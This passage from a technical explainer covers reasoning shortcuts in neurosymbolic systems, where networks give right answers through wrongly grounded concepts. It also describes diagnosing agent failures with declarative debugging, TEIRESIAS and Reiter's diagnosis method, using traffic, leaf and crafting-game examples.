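| Neither | 2 | 0 | 0 | 98 |

The car makes the right decision in 392 of the 400 pictures, or 98 percent, but the network gets both concepts right in only 201. Nearly all of the "pedestrian only" pictures are in the "red light only" column of the table, which means that the network has merged the two concepts. If the errors were scattered over the table, the network would probably just need more training.

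If the network had instead swapped the two concepts, always labeling pedestrians "red light" and red lights "pedestrian", the team could repair the system by swapping the names back. Renaming can't repair a network that merges the two concepts, because its output doesn't distinguish them.

The sample should include pictures that show each concept without the others, even if such scenes are rare on the road. If pedestrians appear only at red lights in the sample, the table can't show whether the network distinguishes pedestrians from red lights. The sample should also include combinations that were missing from training. Marconato and colleagues' survey extends the definition of a shortcut to networks that identify the concepts correctly in training but not in new combinations. After checking the symbols, the team can change a rule, as in the ambulance example, and see whether the answers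 are still right.

People can sometimes spot a wrong grounding without labelling anything. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) examines systems for Pathfinder, a yes-or-no picture task in which the network has to report dots and the paths between them. When the researchers drew the network's dots and paths over the pictures, they found much the same simple circuit in every picture. The system used this circuit to classify the pictures, though it didn't match what was in them. Its accuracy nearly matched that of a plain neural network, so accuracy alone would not have exposed the problem.

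### Symbols for leaves

The network has more room for error with leaves than with traffic lights. *DPNL* (2026) describes a task in which a network assigns a photographed leaf one of six values for its margin, five for its shape and four for its texture. A symbolic function then maps these values to one of 11 species. Since there are 120 combinations of values, several can lead to the same species, and the network may get the species right with the wrong description.

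*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) reports a human check of symbols on a leaf-classification dataset. Researchers got symbols from a network trained through a program written in Scallop, a language for neural-symbolic systems. They also prompted Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, for symbols and gave those to the program. They then took leaves for which Gemini's symbols led to the wrong species and Scallop's to the right one, and asked people recruited through the website Prolific whether Scallop's symbols were correct. Overall, people disagreed with Scallop's symbols, which the paper calls "symbol hallucination".

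The result shows that a right answer can be poor evidence that the symbols behind it are correct, even when a competing system got the answer wrong. It doesn't show how often Scallop's symbols are wrong in general, because the researchers selected cases in which the two systems differed in a particular way. In another example from the paper, a trained system reached the right answer without having learned the intended distinction between small and large objects.

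The program may also be at fault. The paper includes cases in which an imperfect program gives the right answer only when the symbols are wrong. Suppose the program requires a species to have smooth-edged leaves, but the leaves in the photographs have teeth. A network trained on the species labels will learn to classify those leaves as smooth. Retraining it on correct leaf labels will then make the species answers worse, because the program will reject leaves correctly labelled as toothed. Reviewers should therefore also check the rule that uses a symbol when they disagree with the symbol but the answer is right.

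### What rsbench measures

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, present rsbench, a set of tasks in arithmetic, logic and driving on which shortcuts are known to occur. For most tasks, it can generate new data, including unfamiliar combinations of concepts. It scores answers and concepts separately, produces confusion tables, and measures "collapse", the share of possible concept combinations that the network never outputs:

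collapse = 1 − p/m

Here m is the number of combinations in the confusion table, and p is the number that the network uses at least once. A network that calls everything either "red light only" or "neither" uses two of the four combinations in the traffic table, so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The network in the table has a collapse of zero because it used the other two combinations a few times. So do the flipped bits. A high collapse is a useful warning, but a low one doesn't show that the concepts are right.

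One rsbench task asks for the sum of two handwritten digits, with training pairs that are either both even or both odd. DeepProbLog scored 94 for the sums and 6 for the digits, and used only about half of the ten available digits. In an example from *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), a network could get sums right and digits wrong by interpreting every pair that sums to 10 as an 8 and a 2.

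For the driving task, Bortolotti and colleagues used computer-generated traffic scenes to test the ambulance example. They trained five kinds of model on the ordinary rules, then tested them with an emergency rule. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic | 82 | 46 | 72 |
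| Concept-bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and learns how to combine them | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network built on CLIP, a pretrained image model | 90 | 43 | 81 |

All five did worse under the emergency rule. The concept-bottleneck model had the best concepts, but it was the only one given concept labels, on about 700 examples. The ordinary network and the CLIP model don't output concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues estimated them from the networks' internal activity, which adds noise.

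The concept scores don't predict which model performs best under the new rule. The CLIP model had the lowest concept score and the highest score under the emergency rule, although the noise makes this comparison uncertain. An average over many concepts can also hide the one confusion that matters. Before using a network with new rules, a team should test it with those rules as well as measure its concepts.

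### Counting shortcuts before training

People can look for shortcuts before training a network, because shortcuts depend largely on the rules and the training examples. The rsbench program countrss expresses the task as a logical formula whose solutions are the concept maps that fit all the training answers, then counts them, at least approximately, with a standard solver. A count of one means that only the intended map fits. For the XOR of three bits, Bortolotti and colleagues report a count of 24 when the training set contains every combination, and 192 when it contains a single example. For "all three bits are 1", the count with full data is 6, one for each possible order of the bits, including the intended one.

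*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a program that searches for shortcuts and another that adds constraints until no shortcuts remain. It also shows that testing only swaps between two concept values, such as 3 and 4, can miss shortcuts. Every swap may produce a wrong answer while a longer cycle, in which, for example, 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1, still produces correct answers. The paper constructs a task where this happens.

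Marconato and colleagues' survey reports two criteria for deciding whether learning can succeed. The first, from He and Li (2025), treats the unknown concepts as a puzzle whose clues are the rules and the training answers. Answers alone are enough to learn the concepts only if the puzzle has a unique solution. The second, from Wang and colleagues (2023), is easy to apply by hand but requires the same network to read each part of the input separately. You give every part the same value and check whether different values lead to different answers. Addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all have different sums, but XOR fails because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 both give 0.

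Passing the second test isn't enough if there is too little training data. The survey gives an example with two training examples: pictures of a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and pictures of a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. Two digits can sum to 9 in ten ways and to 5 in six ways, so 60 maps fit the data, and 59 of them are shortcuts. Adding two well-chosen examples eliminates all 59. A pair of fives with the answer 10 determines what 5 means, and therefore what 4 means, and a 5 and a 3 with the answer 8 then determine the other two digits.

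These methods need a complete description of the concepts and rules, and the number of possible maps grows extremely fast. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) notes that the most pressing question earlier work left open was when, in general, rules are enough to determine the concepts. In an open-ended game, it is also unclear in advance which combinations the agent will meet. In that setting, counting the possible maps can show that the training examples allow more than one meaning, but people still have to check which one the network learned.

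### Repairing the grounding

The most obvious remedy is to train the network on people's concept labels as well as on the answers. In Marconato and colleagues' experiment with real traffic pictures, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. The remedy also depends on accurate labels. The network still merged the concepts for turning left because many pictures had wrong labels for them.

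Labelling enough pictures can take a lot of work. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could fit the labelled combinations and still be wrong about the others. Teams can reduce the work by labelling a few typical examples of each concept and training the network to group new inputs around them. This works only if pictures of the same concept look similar enough to form a group. A large pretrained model could also supply the labels, but such models sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong.

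A second remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. The two training sums above show how much the choice of tasks matters.

| What the network has to get right | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| The sum | 60 |
| The sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sum and the product | 4 |
| The sum, the product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

The sum and product together leave more than the intended map, because neither depends on the order of the digits. A network that exchanges 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, still gets every sum and product right. Marconato and colleagues overlook this in their survey when they claim that the two tasks leave only the intended map. The comparison alone leaves 15 maps, but it determines the order, so all three tasks together leave only the intended map.

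In the 2023 experiments, which used a different small set of digit pairs, DeepProbLog's concept score was 0 after training on sums alone, 38 after training on products alone, and 99.8 after training on both. Finding suitable tasks is difficult. A crafting agent could learn to tell iron from coal if it had a task that needs only one of them, but somebody has to notice that the existing tasks don't distinguish them.

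Reconstruction requires no extra labels. A second network redraws the input from the symbols and information about style, such as handwriting. If the first network labels both 2 and 5 as "4", the symbol doesn't show which digit to draw, so training discourages merging them. But if the first network consistently swaps two digits, the second can learn the same swap and draw them perfectly. Reconstruction therefore can't prevent the flipped bits in the XOR example. It is also hard to apply to busy street scenes, where a pedestrian may occupy a small part of the picture.

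Designers can also make the network process each object separately. Marconato and colleagues tested this with DeepProbLog networks on the XOR of three bits, using full training data. All 30 networks learned a shortcut without this restriction, and none did with it. The odd number of bits probably helped, because flipping all three bits changes the XOR. Flipping both bits in a two-bit version doesn't change it, so that version would still allow a shortcut.

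The restriction wasn't enough when the training data contained only even pairs and odd pairs. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.1, and adding either concept labels or reconstruction didn't change it. Adding both, along with a penalty that encourages the network to use all the digits, raised it to 96.2. With the same combination, a different system trained with Semantic Loss reached only 47.2. A remedy that works for one system may not work for another, so a team has to repeat the human check after retraining.

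*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) offers another remedy. It uses general knowledge about how the hidden concepts relate to each other as a preference during training, and the network still needs only answers to learn from. This could help the network learn the intended concepts when their relations differ from those of the alternatives, but it would help less with two concepts that have the same relations to everything else.

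### Measuring which symbols are uncertain

If a team can't remove every shortcut, it can try to identify which symbols are affected. An ordinary system's confidence is little help, because it is often very high even for wrongly grounded concepts. One method, called bears, trains several networks to get the answers right while encouraging them to learn different concepts. One network may treat pedestrians as red lights while another treats red lights as pedestrians. Their average is then uncertain about both concepts but confident about green lights, because the networks agree on those. According to Marconato and colleagues' survey, five to ten networks are enough in practice.

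People can use this to decide which concepts to label first. In the traffic example, they could label pedestrians and red lights and leave green lights for later. In experiments reported in the survey, choosing labels this way dealt with shortcuts using fewer labels than standard selection methods. But measuring uncertainty doesn't remove shortcuts by itself, and agreement between the networks doesn't prove that a grounding is correct. They may all have learned the same shortcut, so it is still worth labelling a few examples of the "certain" concepts.

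The system also needs to represent uncertainty about combinations of concepts, not just individual ones. In the XOR task, suppose the true bits are (1, 0) and the system can't determine whether it has flipped them. It should give a probability of one half to (1, 0) and one half to (0, 1), both of which lead to the right answer. If it stores a separate probability of one half for each bit, it gives a quarter to each of the four combinations, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lead to the wrong answer. Many systems store separate probabilities because this makes the calculations faster. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids the problem by using a single network that fills in the concepts step by step.

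### When the agent learns the rules too

In all the examples so far, people supplied correct rules. But a neural-symbolic agent may learn both its rules and its concepts, and errors in one can then hide errors in the other. The survey calls it a joint reasoning shortcut when the system gets the answers right with wrong concepts, wrong rules or both.

A system can recognise every concept correctly and still learn the wrong rule. In a variation on an example from Marconato and colleagues' survey, a system has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. It correctly recognises odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, but it never sees an even digit followed by an odd one in training. It learns to subtract the second value from the first, which gives the right answer for every pair in training but −1 instead of 1 for the missing pair.

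| First digit | Second digit | Correct answer | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (0) | Even (0) | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Odd (1) | Odd (1) | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Odd (1) | Even (0) | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Even (0) | Odd (1), not in training | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

A confusion table would show no errors here because the concepts are right, but someone who reads the rule or tries the missing combination will find the fault immediately.

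The remedies work less well against joint shortcuts. The survey reports that joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and that concept labels and extra tasks help but don't remove them all. It isn't known whether stronger remedies exist.

Some joint shortcuts are harmless until a reviewer intervenes. Suppose a wooden pickaxe is enough to collect coal in the crafting game, and an agent's "iron" detector fires only on coal. The agent learns the rule that a wooden pickaxe lets it collect "iron", which works because the symbol stands for coal. A reviewer who knows the game will see a false statement about iron and change the rule to require a stone pickaxe, and the agent will then stop collecting coal with a wooden one. The right repair is to rename the symbol, so reviewers should check what the symbols in a learned rule refer to before they edit it.

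### An agent that exchanged a gem and a pickaxe

An agent has more opportunities than a picture classifier to reveal that it has learned the wrong meaning for a symbol, but only if its tasks require telling the right meaning from the wrong one. Marconato and colleagues' survey describes work by Umili and colleagues (2024) on agents that learn to follow instructions in a small grid world. One instruction is to reach the pickaxe and the gem before going to the door, and to avoid lava at all times. The agent has the instruction as a formal rule, but must learn from rewards which objects the symbols refer to.

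This instruction requires the agent to visit both the pickaxe and the gem, in either order, so the agent can call the gem "pickaxe" and the pickaxe "gem" and still receive the full reward. It can't swap the names of the gem and the lava in the same way, because entering the lava would break the instruction.

Umili and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds all the shortcuts allowed by such an instruction, more than a thousand times faster than trying every possible map. They applied it to instructions that researchers commonly use to train agents and found an extremely large number of shortcuts. When an agent performed only one task, these shortcuts didn't harm its performance, because it still distinguished all the relevant objects and only their names were wrong. The swapped names can cause failures when the agent reuses its symbols for other tasks.

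For example, if someone asks this agent to fetch only the pickaxe, it will go to the gem. A person who saw only this failure might blame the agent's planning or the new instruction. A recording that displays the agent's symbols next to the objects would show the swap before anyone gave the agent the new task.

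## Tracing a failure to wrong or missing knowledge

If an agent fetches a gem when someone asks for a pickaxe, it may have attached the names to the wrong objects, believed something false about where pickaxes are, lacked a rule for reaching one, or slipped while moving. Each cause needs a different repair, and a person who guesses wrong may change knowledge that was correct. Working through the agent's trace usually narrows down the cause if the trace is detailed enough.

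### What the trace has to record

For each step, the trace should contain the raw observation, such as a picture, and the symbols the neural network produced from it. Without both, nobody can check the grounding. The trace should also contain the action, the result the agent predicted, the actual result, and every item that led to the decision, including any rule that blocked an alternative. To rerun the case, reviewers also need a saved copy of the starting situation and the version of the knowledge base in use.

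A trace should distinguish conditions that the agent found to be true from those it never checked. In OntoAct, Lee and colleagues give every condition one of three values: true, false or unknown. A false condition blocks an action, but a missing reading alone does not, so an agent can act while a condition is still unknown. A trace that recorded only "check passed" would then suggest that the agent had evidence for that condition.

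A symbolic reasoner's derivation lists exactly the items it used to make a decision. A language model's account of its own decision is less reliable. *AutoManual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose language model names the rules it is considering before it writes each plan. A reviewer can start from those rules, but the model may name a rule without following it, or rely on something it doesn't name.

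### The first step that went differently

Suppose the crafting agent has to collect iron and leaves the following trace.

| Step | Action | Predicted result | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gather wood | One wood | One wood |
| 2 | Walk to the table | Table nearby | Table nearby |
| 3 | Make a stone pickaxe | A stone pickaxe | No change |
| 4 | Walk to the iron | Iron within reach | Iron within reach |
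| 5 | Collect the iron | One iron | No change |

The task fails at step 5, but the first mismatch between prediction and outcome is at step 3. The earliest mismatch is the best place to start, because later ones may be consequences of it. Here, step 5 fails because the agent has no pickaxe. Someone who looks only at that step might blame K2, the correct rule that a stone pickaxe lets the agent collect iron.

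The error can occur before the first mismatch in the trace. An agent that predicts only whether actions succeed, as WALL-E does, won't detect a false belief about how much wood a table takes until it runs out of wood. It therefore helps to compare the agent's beliefs with the actual situation for a few steps before the mismatch.

If the agent found no plan, there is no failed action to examine, so the reviewer first checks whether the planner finished its search. A search that ran out of time doesn't show that the knowledge base allows no plan. If the search finished, the reviewer can write down a plan that would work and go through it to find the first step that the agent's knowledge doesn't allow. That step plays the same role as the first mismatch.

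### Five questions to ask in order

| Question | How to check | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Were the observed facts right? | Compare the symbols with the raw observations | The grounding |
| Did the agent derive something false? | Work back through the derivation | A false item |
| Was the agent unable to derive something true? | Work through the derivations that failed | A missing or over-restrictive item |
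| Did the agent ignore correct knowledge? | See what follows from the stored items alone | The part of the agent that makes decisions |
| Did the execution fail, or has the world changed? | Repeat the action, then repeat an earlier success | The controller, or an outdated item |

The reviewer checks the observed facts first because a false fact can lead a true rule to a false conclusion. If K4, the iron detector that also fires on coal, marks a lump of coal as iron, the agent concludes from K2 that it can collect iron there. A reviewer who started with the rules would see K2 produce a false conclusion and might change K2, even though the rule is correct. Comparing the symbol with the picture prevents this mistake, and a confusion table can then show whether the detector regularly mistakes coal for iron.

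A failure can have several causes, so finding one doesn't settle the remaining questions.

### Finding the false item

In *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983), Shapiro developed exact methods for tracing false and missing conclusions in logic programs. In both, an oracle, usually the user, judges a series of statements about a particular situation, and the method uses those judgments to locate the fault. The user doesn't have to read the program, which is a considerable advantage because people often overlook a missing condition when they read a rule.

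The method for false conclusions uses a proof tree. The false conclusion is at the top, and below each statement are the statements from which a rule derived it. The search works as follows:

1. Start at the false conclusion.
2. Ask the oracle about the statements directly below it.
3. If one of them is false, move to that statement and repeat.
4. If all of them are true, stop. The rule that connects them to the current statement is wrong.

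The search must end because the tree is finite. It ends either at a rule that derived a false statement from true ones, which a correct rule can't do, or at a false statement with nothing below it. In the second case, the error is the statement itself, which is a stored fact or an observation.

For the failed attempt to collect iron, the proof tree contains six statements.

| Statement | Derived from | True? |
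|---|---|---|
| P1: The agent can get iron with what it has | P2 and P3, by combining the steps of the plan | No |
| P2: The agent can make a stone pickaxe | P4 and P5, by K1 | No |
| P3: With a stone pickaxe, the agent can collect iron from this lump | P6, by K2 | Yes |
| P4: The agent is near a table | Observation | Yes |
| P5: The agent has at least one wood | Observation | Yes |
| P6: This lump is iron | Iron detector | Yes |

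P1 is false, so the search moves to the statements below it and finds that P2 is also false. K1 derived P2 from P4 and P5, which are both true, so K1 is wrong. Finding this error didn't require anyone to notice that the rule doesn't mention stone. In this case, nobody had to judge P2 either, because the game's rejection of the command showed that it was false. An agent's environment can often act as the oracle for statements about what is possible.

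If the lump had been coal, P6 would also have been false, and the tree would have contained two errors. A search down through P2 would find K1 and miss K4, but another search after K1 is repaired can find K4. Drabent's *The Prolog debugger and declarative programming* (2019) similarly notes that one way of searching a trace may locate an error other than the one that caused the original wrong answer, but that this error is still real and should be corrected.

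Some questions have no clear answer. Drabent discusses a faulty program, taken from Shapiro, that sorts 2, 1, 3 into 2, 3, 1. The program sorts everything after the first number, then inserts that number into the result. Here it had already sorted 1, 3 into 3, 1, so the oracle might be asked whether 2, 3, 1 is the right result of inserting 2 into 3, 1. Nobody intended the program to insert numbers into an unsorted list, so neither "yes" nor "no" is obviously right. Drabent's two specifications help here too. In tracing a false conclusion, the oracle can accept any result the program is allowed to derive, even one it isn't required to derive.

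### Finding the gap

The search for the cause of a missing conclusion starts from a true statement that the agent couldn't derive. For each rule that could have produced the statement, the search checks whether the agent found everything it should have found for each of the rule's conditions. If something is missing, the search moves to that condition. If nothing is missing and still no rule yields the statement, the gap is in the rules for that kind of statement.

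Questions about missing answers are harder than questions about false conclusions. In an example in *The Prolog Debugger and Declarative Programming. Examples* (2020), the oracle sees a query with the answers the program found and has to decide whether any are missing. A person can usually tell whether a given statement is true, but may not think of a correct answer that the program left out.

Suppose the crafting agent is near a table, has iron, coal and plenty of stone, and must smelt the iron, but its planner finds no plan. The agent has a rule that it can smelt iron if it has iron, has coal and can get a furnace, so a person checks these three conditions. The agent's knowledge includes its iron and coal, but the planner found no way to get a furnace, although the game would let the agent place one there. The person then looks for a rule that concludes "the agent can place a furnace here".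 The knowledge base has no such rule, so the person traces the failure to K3, the missing rule.

According to Drabent, the method can only locate a whole procedure, meaning all the rules for one relation. It can't determine which part of the procedure is wrong or whether a rule is missing. This makes no difference for K3, because the agent has no furnace rules. But suppose it had one that allowed furnaces only in daylight, and the failure happened at night. The search would locate the same procedure, and a person would have to decide whether to remove the daylight condition or write a second rule for the night.

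An overly restrictive prohibition is easier to locate. If a rule forbids placing furnaces at night, the agent can derive the false conclusion "I cannot place a furnace here". That conclusion has a proof tree, so reviewers can find the prohibition with the method for false conclusions, as long as the trace recorded it.

### Keeping the questions few

An agent's plan may depend on hundreds of statements, and judging them all would be tedious. In Shapiro's divide-and-query strategy, the reviewer judges the statement whose branch contains as close as possible to half of the remaining tree. If the statement is false, its branch contains an error, so the search continues only there. If it is true, the search can ignore that branch.

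In the iron example, P2 and the statements below it make up three of the six statements in the tree, so asking about P2 first removes half the tree whatever the answer is. After that, only P4 and P5 need to be checked, for a total of three questions instead of a possible four.

Halving saves more questions on larger proofs. If 64 statements form a chain, each derived from the next, checking them one at a time from the top could take 63 questions, while halving takes six. The saving disappears if one conclusion depends directly on 63 separate facts, because each branch then contains only one statement. But such facts are often observations, and in a simulated world a program can check those without a person's help.

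Insa and Silva (2011) showed in *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)* that divide and query doesn't always choose the best question, even with a later improvement that researchers long believed kept the number of questions to a minimum. They presented a version that does. *The Prolog debugger and declarative programming* suggests a simpler way to reduce how much of the trace a person must check. After finding a false statement in a long run, they can restart the program with that statement as the query. The new trace is never longer than the old one and may be much shorter.

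*On Feasibility of Declarative Diagnosis* (2023) reports that these algorithms, at least in their basic form, have proved somewhat inconvenient in practice. A person who already has a good idea where the fault is may find a strict sequence of questions tiresome and prefer to browse the tree and go straight to the suspicious statement. They can still apply the same stopping rule.

### An expert repairs a medical program

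*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts correct the rules of another program, MYCIN, after a bad result. MYCIN asked about a patient, inferred which bacteria were probably causing an infection and recommended antibiotics.

In Davis's demonstration, MYCIN names two bacteria, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* shouldn't be there and that two other bacteria are missing. TEIRESIAS starts with the wrong conclusion and displays the rule behind it, Rule 184, which gives weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* if the organism has a certain stain, shape and response to oxygen and its category has not been identified. The expert accepts the rule but says the last condition should have failed, because MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae.

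TEIRESIAS then shows the two existing rules that could have established this category and marks the condition that kept each from applying. The expert confirms that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule must be missing.

The false conclusion about *Pseudomonas* thus came from missing knowledge. Rule 184 depends on the absence of knowledge, so it can fire wrongly even when every rule in the system is correct. Anyone tracing such a conclusion has to look for a missing item instead of a false one. The same error can occur in any agent that treats what it can't derive as false, or that permits an action unless a rule forbids it.

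The expert types a new rule in English with two conditions: the type of infection, and a culture taken from a normally sterile part of the body. TEIRESIAS misinterprets these as four conditions, and the expert corrects them. The program then reports that similar rules usually mention where the organism entered the body. The expert agrees to add such a condition, and the program fills in the digestive tract because that was the entry point in this patient. Davis acknowledges that the right condition may be more general. The new rule may therefore be too restrictive, and rerunning the same patient's case cannot reveal this.

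When TEIRESIAS reruns the consultation with the saved answers, all three errors disappear. Rule 184 no longer fires, and another rule can now use the category to identify the two missing bacteria. TEIRESIAS stores the new rule with its author, the date, the patient and the expert's reason for adding it. Davis included the reason because experts on the project were sometimes astonished by an old rule and wondered why anyone had written it.

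The demonstration was easier than most real cases. Davis created the fault by deleting a single rule, so a single rule could repair it. He considered the approach best suited to a nearly finished knowledge base, and less useful when whole areas of a subject are missing. He also left the problem of working out how a new rule affects the others largely unsolved.

As a last resort, the expert could tell TEIRESIAS that the result was wrong but they could find no error in the reasoning. Davis took this to mean that the program applying the rules might be faulty. This was unlikely in MYCIN, which applied its rules mechanically, but it is often a possibility in an agent whose decisions come from a language model.

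### When the agent ignores what it knows

A language model can be given a correct rule and not follow it. To test for this, a person can run a symbolic reasoner on the observed facts and the stored items, without the language model. If the reasoner derives the right decision, the knowledge was sufficient, and the agent failed to use it. Adding another rule is then unlikely to help, though clearer wording might.

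This test needs formal rules. AutoManual's rules are in ordinary language, with examples in code, so a language model judges instead. One model, the Planner, attempts a task. Another, the Builder, reads the trace and assigns the main error to one of two causes. It chooses "imperfect rules" if the Planner met something that the rules don't fully document, or if the rules don't describe how to succeed at that type of task. It chooses "imperfect agent" if the rules cover the situation but the Planner didn't follow them carefully. The Builder's choice determines the instructions it gets for changing the rules.

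| Outcome of the task | Cause of the main error | What the Builder does |
|---|---|---|
| Success without errors | None | Records the successful steps and any reusable code |
| Success after errors | Imperfect rules | Records these and how the Planner corrected its mistake |
| Success after errors | Imperfect agent | Updates existing rules and emphasises what the Planner missed |
| Failure | Imperfect rules | Records the unsolved error without proposing a definite cause |
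| Failure | Imperfect agent | Emphasises what the Planner missed |

Caution after an unexplained failure is sensible because a guess at the cause could become a false rule. Chen and colleagues tested the whole procedure with GPT-4-turbo on ALFWorld, a text world of household tasks. Sorting the cases raised the success rate from 93.8 to 97.4 percent, a gain of about five of the 134 test tasks, and reduced the average number of errors per task from 1.0 to 0.3. This suggests that sorting helps the Builder write better rules, but it doesn't show how often the Builder identified the right cause.

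The two causes also leave out much of what can go wrong. "Imperfect rules" covers only missing knowledge, so a rule that is present but false, like K1, fits neither definition well. The Builder may still correct such a rule, because it has general instructions to check whether existing rules conflict with the new evidence or need updating. But nothing directs it to look for the false rule first. There is also no category for wrong observations, failed movements or changes in the world. Chen and colleagues note that the Planner sometimes hallucinates about its observations as well as ignoring rules.

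A wrong label can reinforce a false rule. Suppose the manual contains K1, which is false, and the Planner sensibly departs from it to look for stone, then fails because a creature attacks. If the Builder attributes the failure to the departure, it will add emphasis to K1.

### When the execution fails or the world changes

A correct decision can still lead to failure if, for example, a robot's hand slips or a creature interrupts the agent. Repeating the failed action from the same saved situation helps separate these cases from errors in the knowledge. If the action sometimes works, chance or imprecise movement probably played a part.

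If the action fails every time, the next step is to repeat a similar action that succeeded earlier, using the current version of the world. Suppose the crafting agent once made a stone pickaxe with one wood and one stone. If repeating that attempt now fails too, something has changed, such as the materials a pickaxe requires after a game update. The rule may have been correct when the agent learned it. If the old attempt still works, the two situations must differ in some way that affects the result, and the rule probably lacks a condition.

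A real factory has no saved situations to restore, but people there can compare the dates of successes and failures in the logs. If a rule always worked until March and has failed ever since, they can look for what someone changed in March.

### Several suspects

Sometimes traces aren't detailed enough to link each failure to a single item, only to a group of items, and the groups for different failures overlap. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) provides a method for such cases. Reiter developed it for systems such as electronic circuits, but it works for a knowledge base if each learned item is treated as a component.

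The method needs a description of how the system behaves when its components work (SD), a list of the components, and the observations (OBS). AB(c) means that component c is abnormal, or faulty. A group of components C is a conflict set if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∈ C} is inconsistent.

In other words, the observations imply that at least one component in C is faulty. A diagnosis is a minimal set of faulty components that explains all the observations, meaning that no component can be left out. Two diagnoses may therefore differ in size. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A minimal hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set and no unnecessary members.

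Suppose the crafting agent has failed at two tasks, and the traces record only that it failed. In task A, the agent had to end up next to iron with a stone pickaxe. It relied on K1 to make the pickaxe and on K4 to recognise the iron. In task B, it started with a stone pickaxe and had to collect iron. It relied on K4 to recognise the iron and on K2 to collect it. The conflict sets are {K1, K4} and {K2, K4}.

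| Suspected items | Explains task A? | Explains task B? | Minimal diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| K1 and K2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| K1 and K4 | Yes | Yes | No, because K4 is enough |
| K1 | Yes | No | No |
| K2 | No | Yes | No |

The diagnoses are therefore K4 alone, or K1 and K2 together. In this game, however, the wrong items are K1 and K4. The method doesn't list that pair because it looks for minimal diagnoses, and a faulty K4 is enough to explain both failures. Items outside a minimal diagnosis may therefore also be wrong.

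Further observations can correct this. The two diagnoses differ on whether the agent had a pickaxe at the end of task A. If only K4 is wrong, K1 worked and the agent had one. If K1 and K2 are wrong, K4 recognised real iron, so the missing pickaxe must have caused the failure. Suppose a person checks the inventory and finds no pickaxe. This rules out K4 alone, leaves K1 with K2, and adds a new diagnosis, K1 with K4. The person then looks at the lump in task B and sees that it was coal, so K4 must be wrong. That rules out K1 with K2 and leaves K1 with K4, the correct pair.

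Reiter showed that this can happen generally. If every existing diagnosis predicts whether a measurement will give a certain result, any new diagnosis consists of one that the measurement ruled out plus at least one more component. In his example of a small arithmetic circuit, two of the four diagnoses predict that a certain value is 6 and the other two predict 4. If the value turns out to be 5, all four are wrong, and four new diagnoses replace them, each with three faulty components. People can safely rule out components one by one only if they know that there is a single fault.

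Engineers often prefer the diagnosis with the fewest faults because they expect components to fail independently. If K1, K2 and K4 each had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, a fault in K4 alone would be nine times as likely as faults in both K1 and K2 (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 against 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). But learned items often share a source. If K1 and K2 came from the same record, and K2 were wrong half the time when K1 was, a fault in K4 alone would be less than twice as likely (0.085 against 0.045). A reviewer should therefore check whether the suspect items came from the same records before accepting the simplest explanation.

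With more suspects, a program has to search for the diagnoses. Reiter's algorithm does this by building a tree of conflict sets. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found that his description of the algorithm could miss some diagnoses, and published a corrected version. *Interactive Debugging of ASP Programs* (2014) applies this kind of diagnosis, combined with Shapiro's idea of an oracle, to programs in answer set programming, the notation NeSyC uses for its rules. The debugger looks for a question to which the remaining diagnoses imply different answers, and each "yes" or "no" eliminates those that imply the opposite.

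Reiter's method can't detect missing knowledge on its own, because someone has to list in advance every component that might fail. K3 isn't in the knowledge base, so no diagnosis can include it. A reviewer can work around this by adding assumptions such as "the agent has all the rules for placing a furnace" to the list of components. If a diagnosis includes that assumption, the reviewer can start looking for a missing conclusion there.

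### Confirming the diagnosis

A diagnosis is a hypothesis, and the natural way to test it is to repair the suspected item and rerun the failed case. Changing one item at a time is best, because if someone corrects K1 and replaces the detector K4 together, a successful rerun won't show which repair was needed.

An agent that uses a language model may behave differently on each run, so one success after a repair can be luck. Suppose the agent used to fail in half of its attempts at a task. Even if the repair had no effect, a single attempt would succeed half the time, but five attempts would all succeed only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). Putting the old item back also helps, because if the failure returns, coincidence is a much less likely explanation.

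The failed case may stop failing for the wrong reason. If someone deletes K1, the agent will stop trying to make a stone pickaxe without stone, but it won't be able to make one even when it has stone. Rerunning earlier successes catches this kind of damage, and the most important ones to rerun are those whose traces show they used the changed item.

People should compare what the agent does in these reruns as well as whether it succeeds. Suppose an expert repairs K1 by requiring two stones when the game needs only one. The failed case now succeeds because the agent collects stone before it goes to the table. An earlier success in which the agent carried one stone may still succeed, but only after the agent goes to find a second stone it doesn't need. This new error would be visible in the trace but not in the final result.

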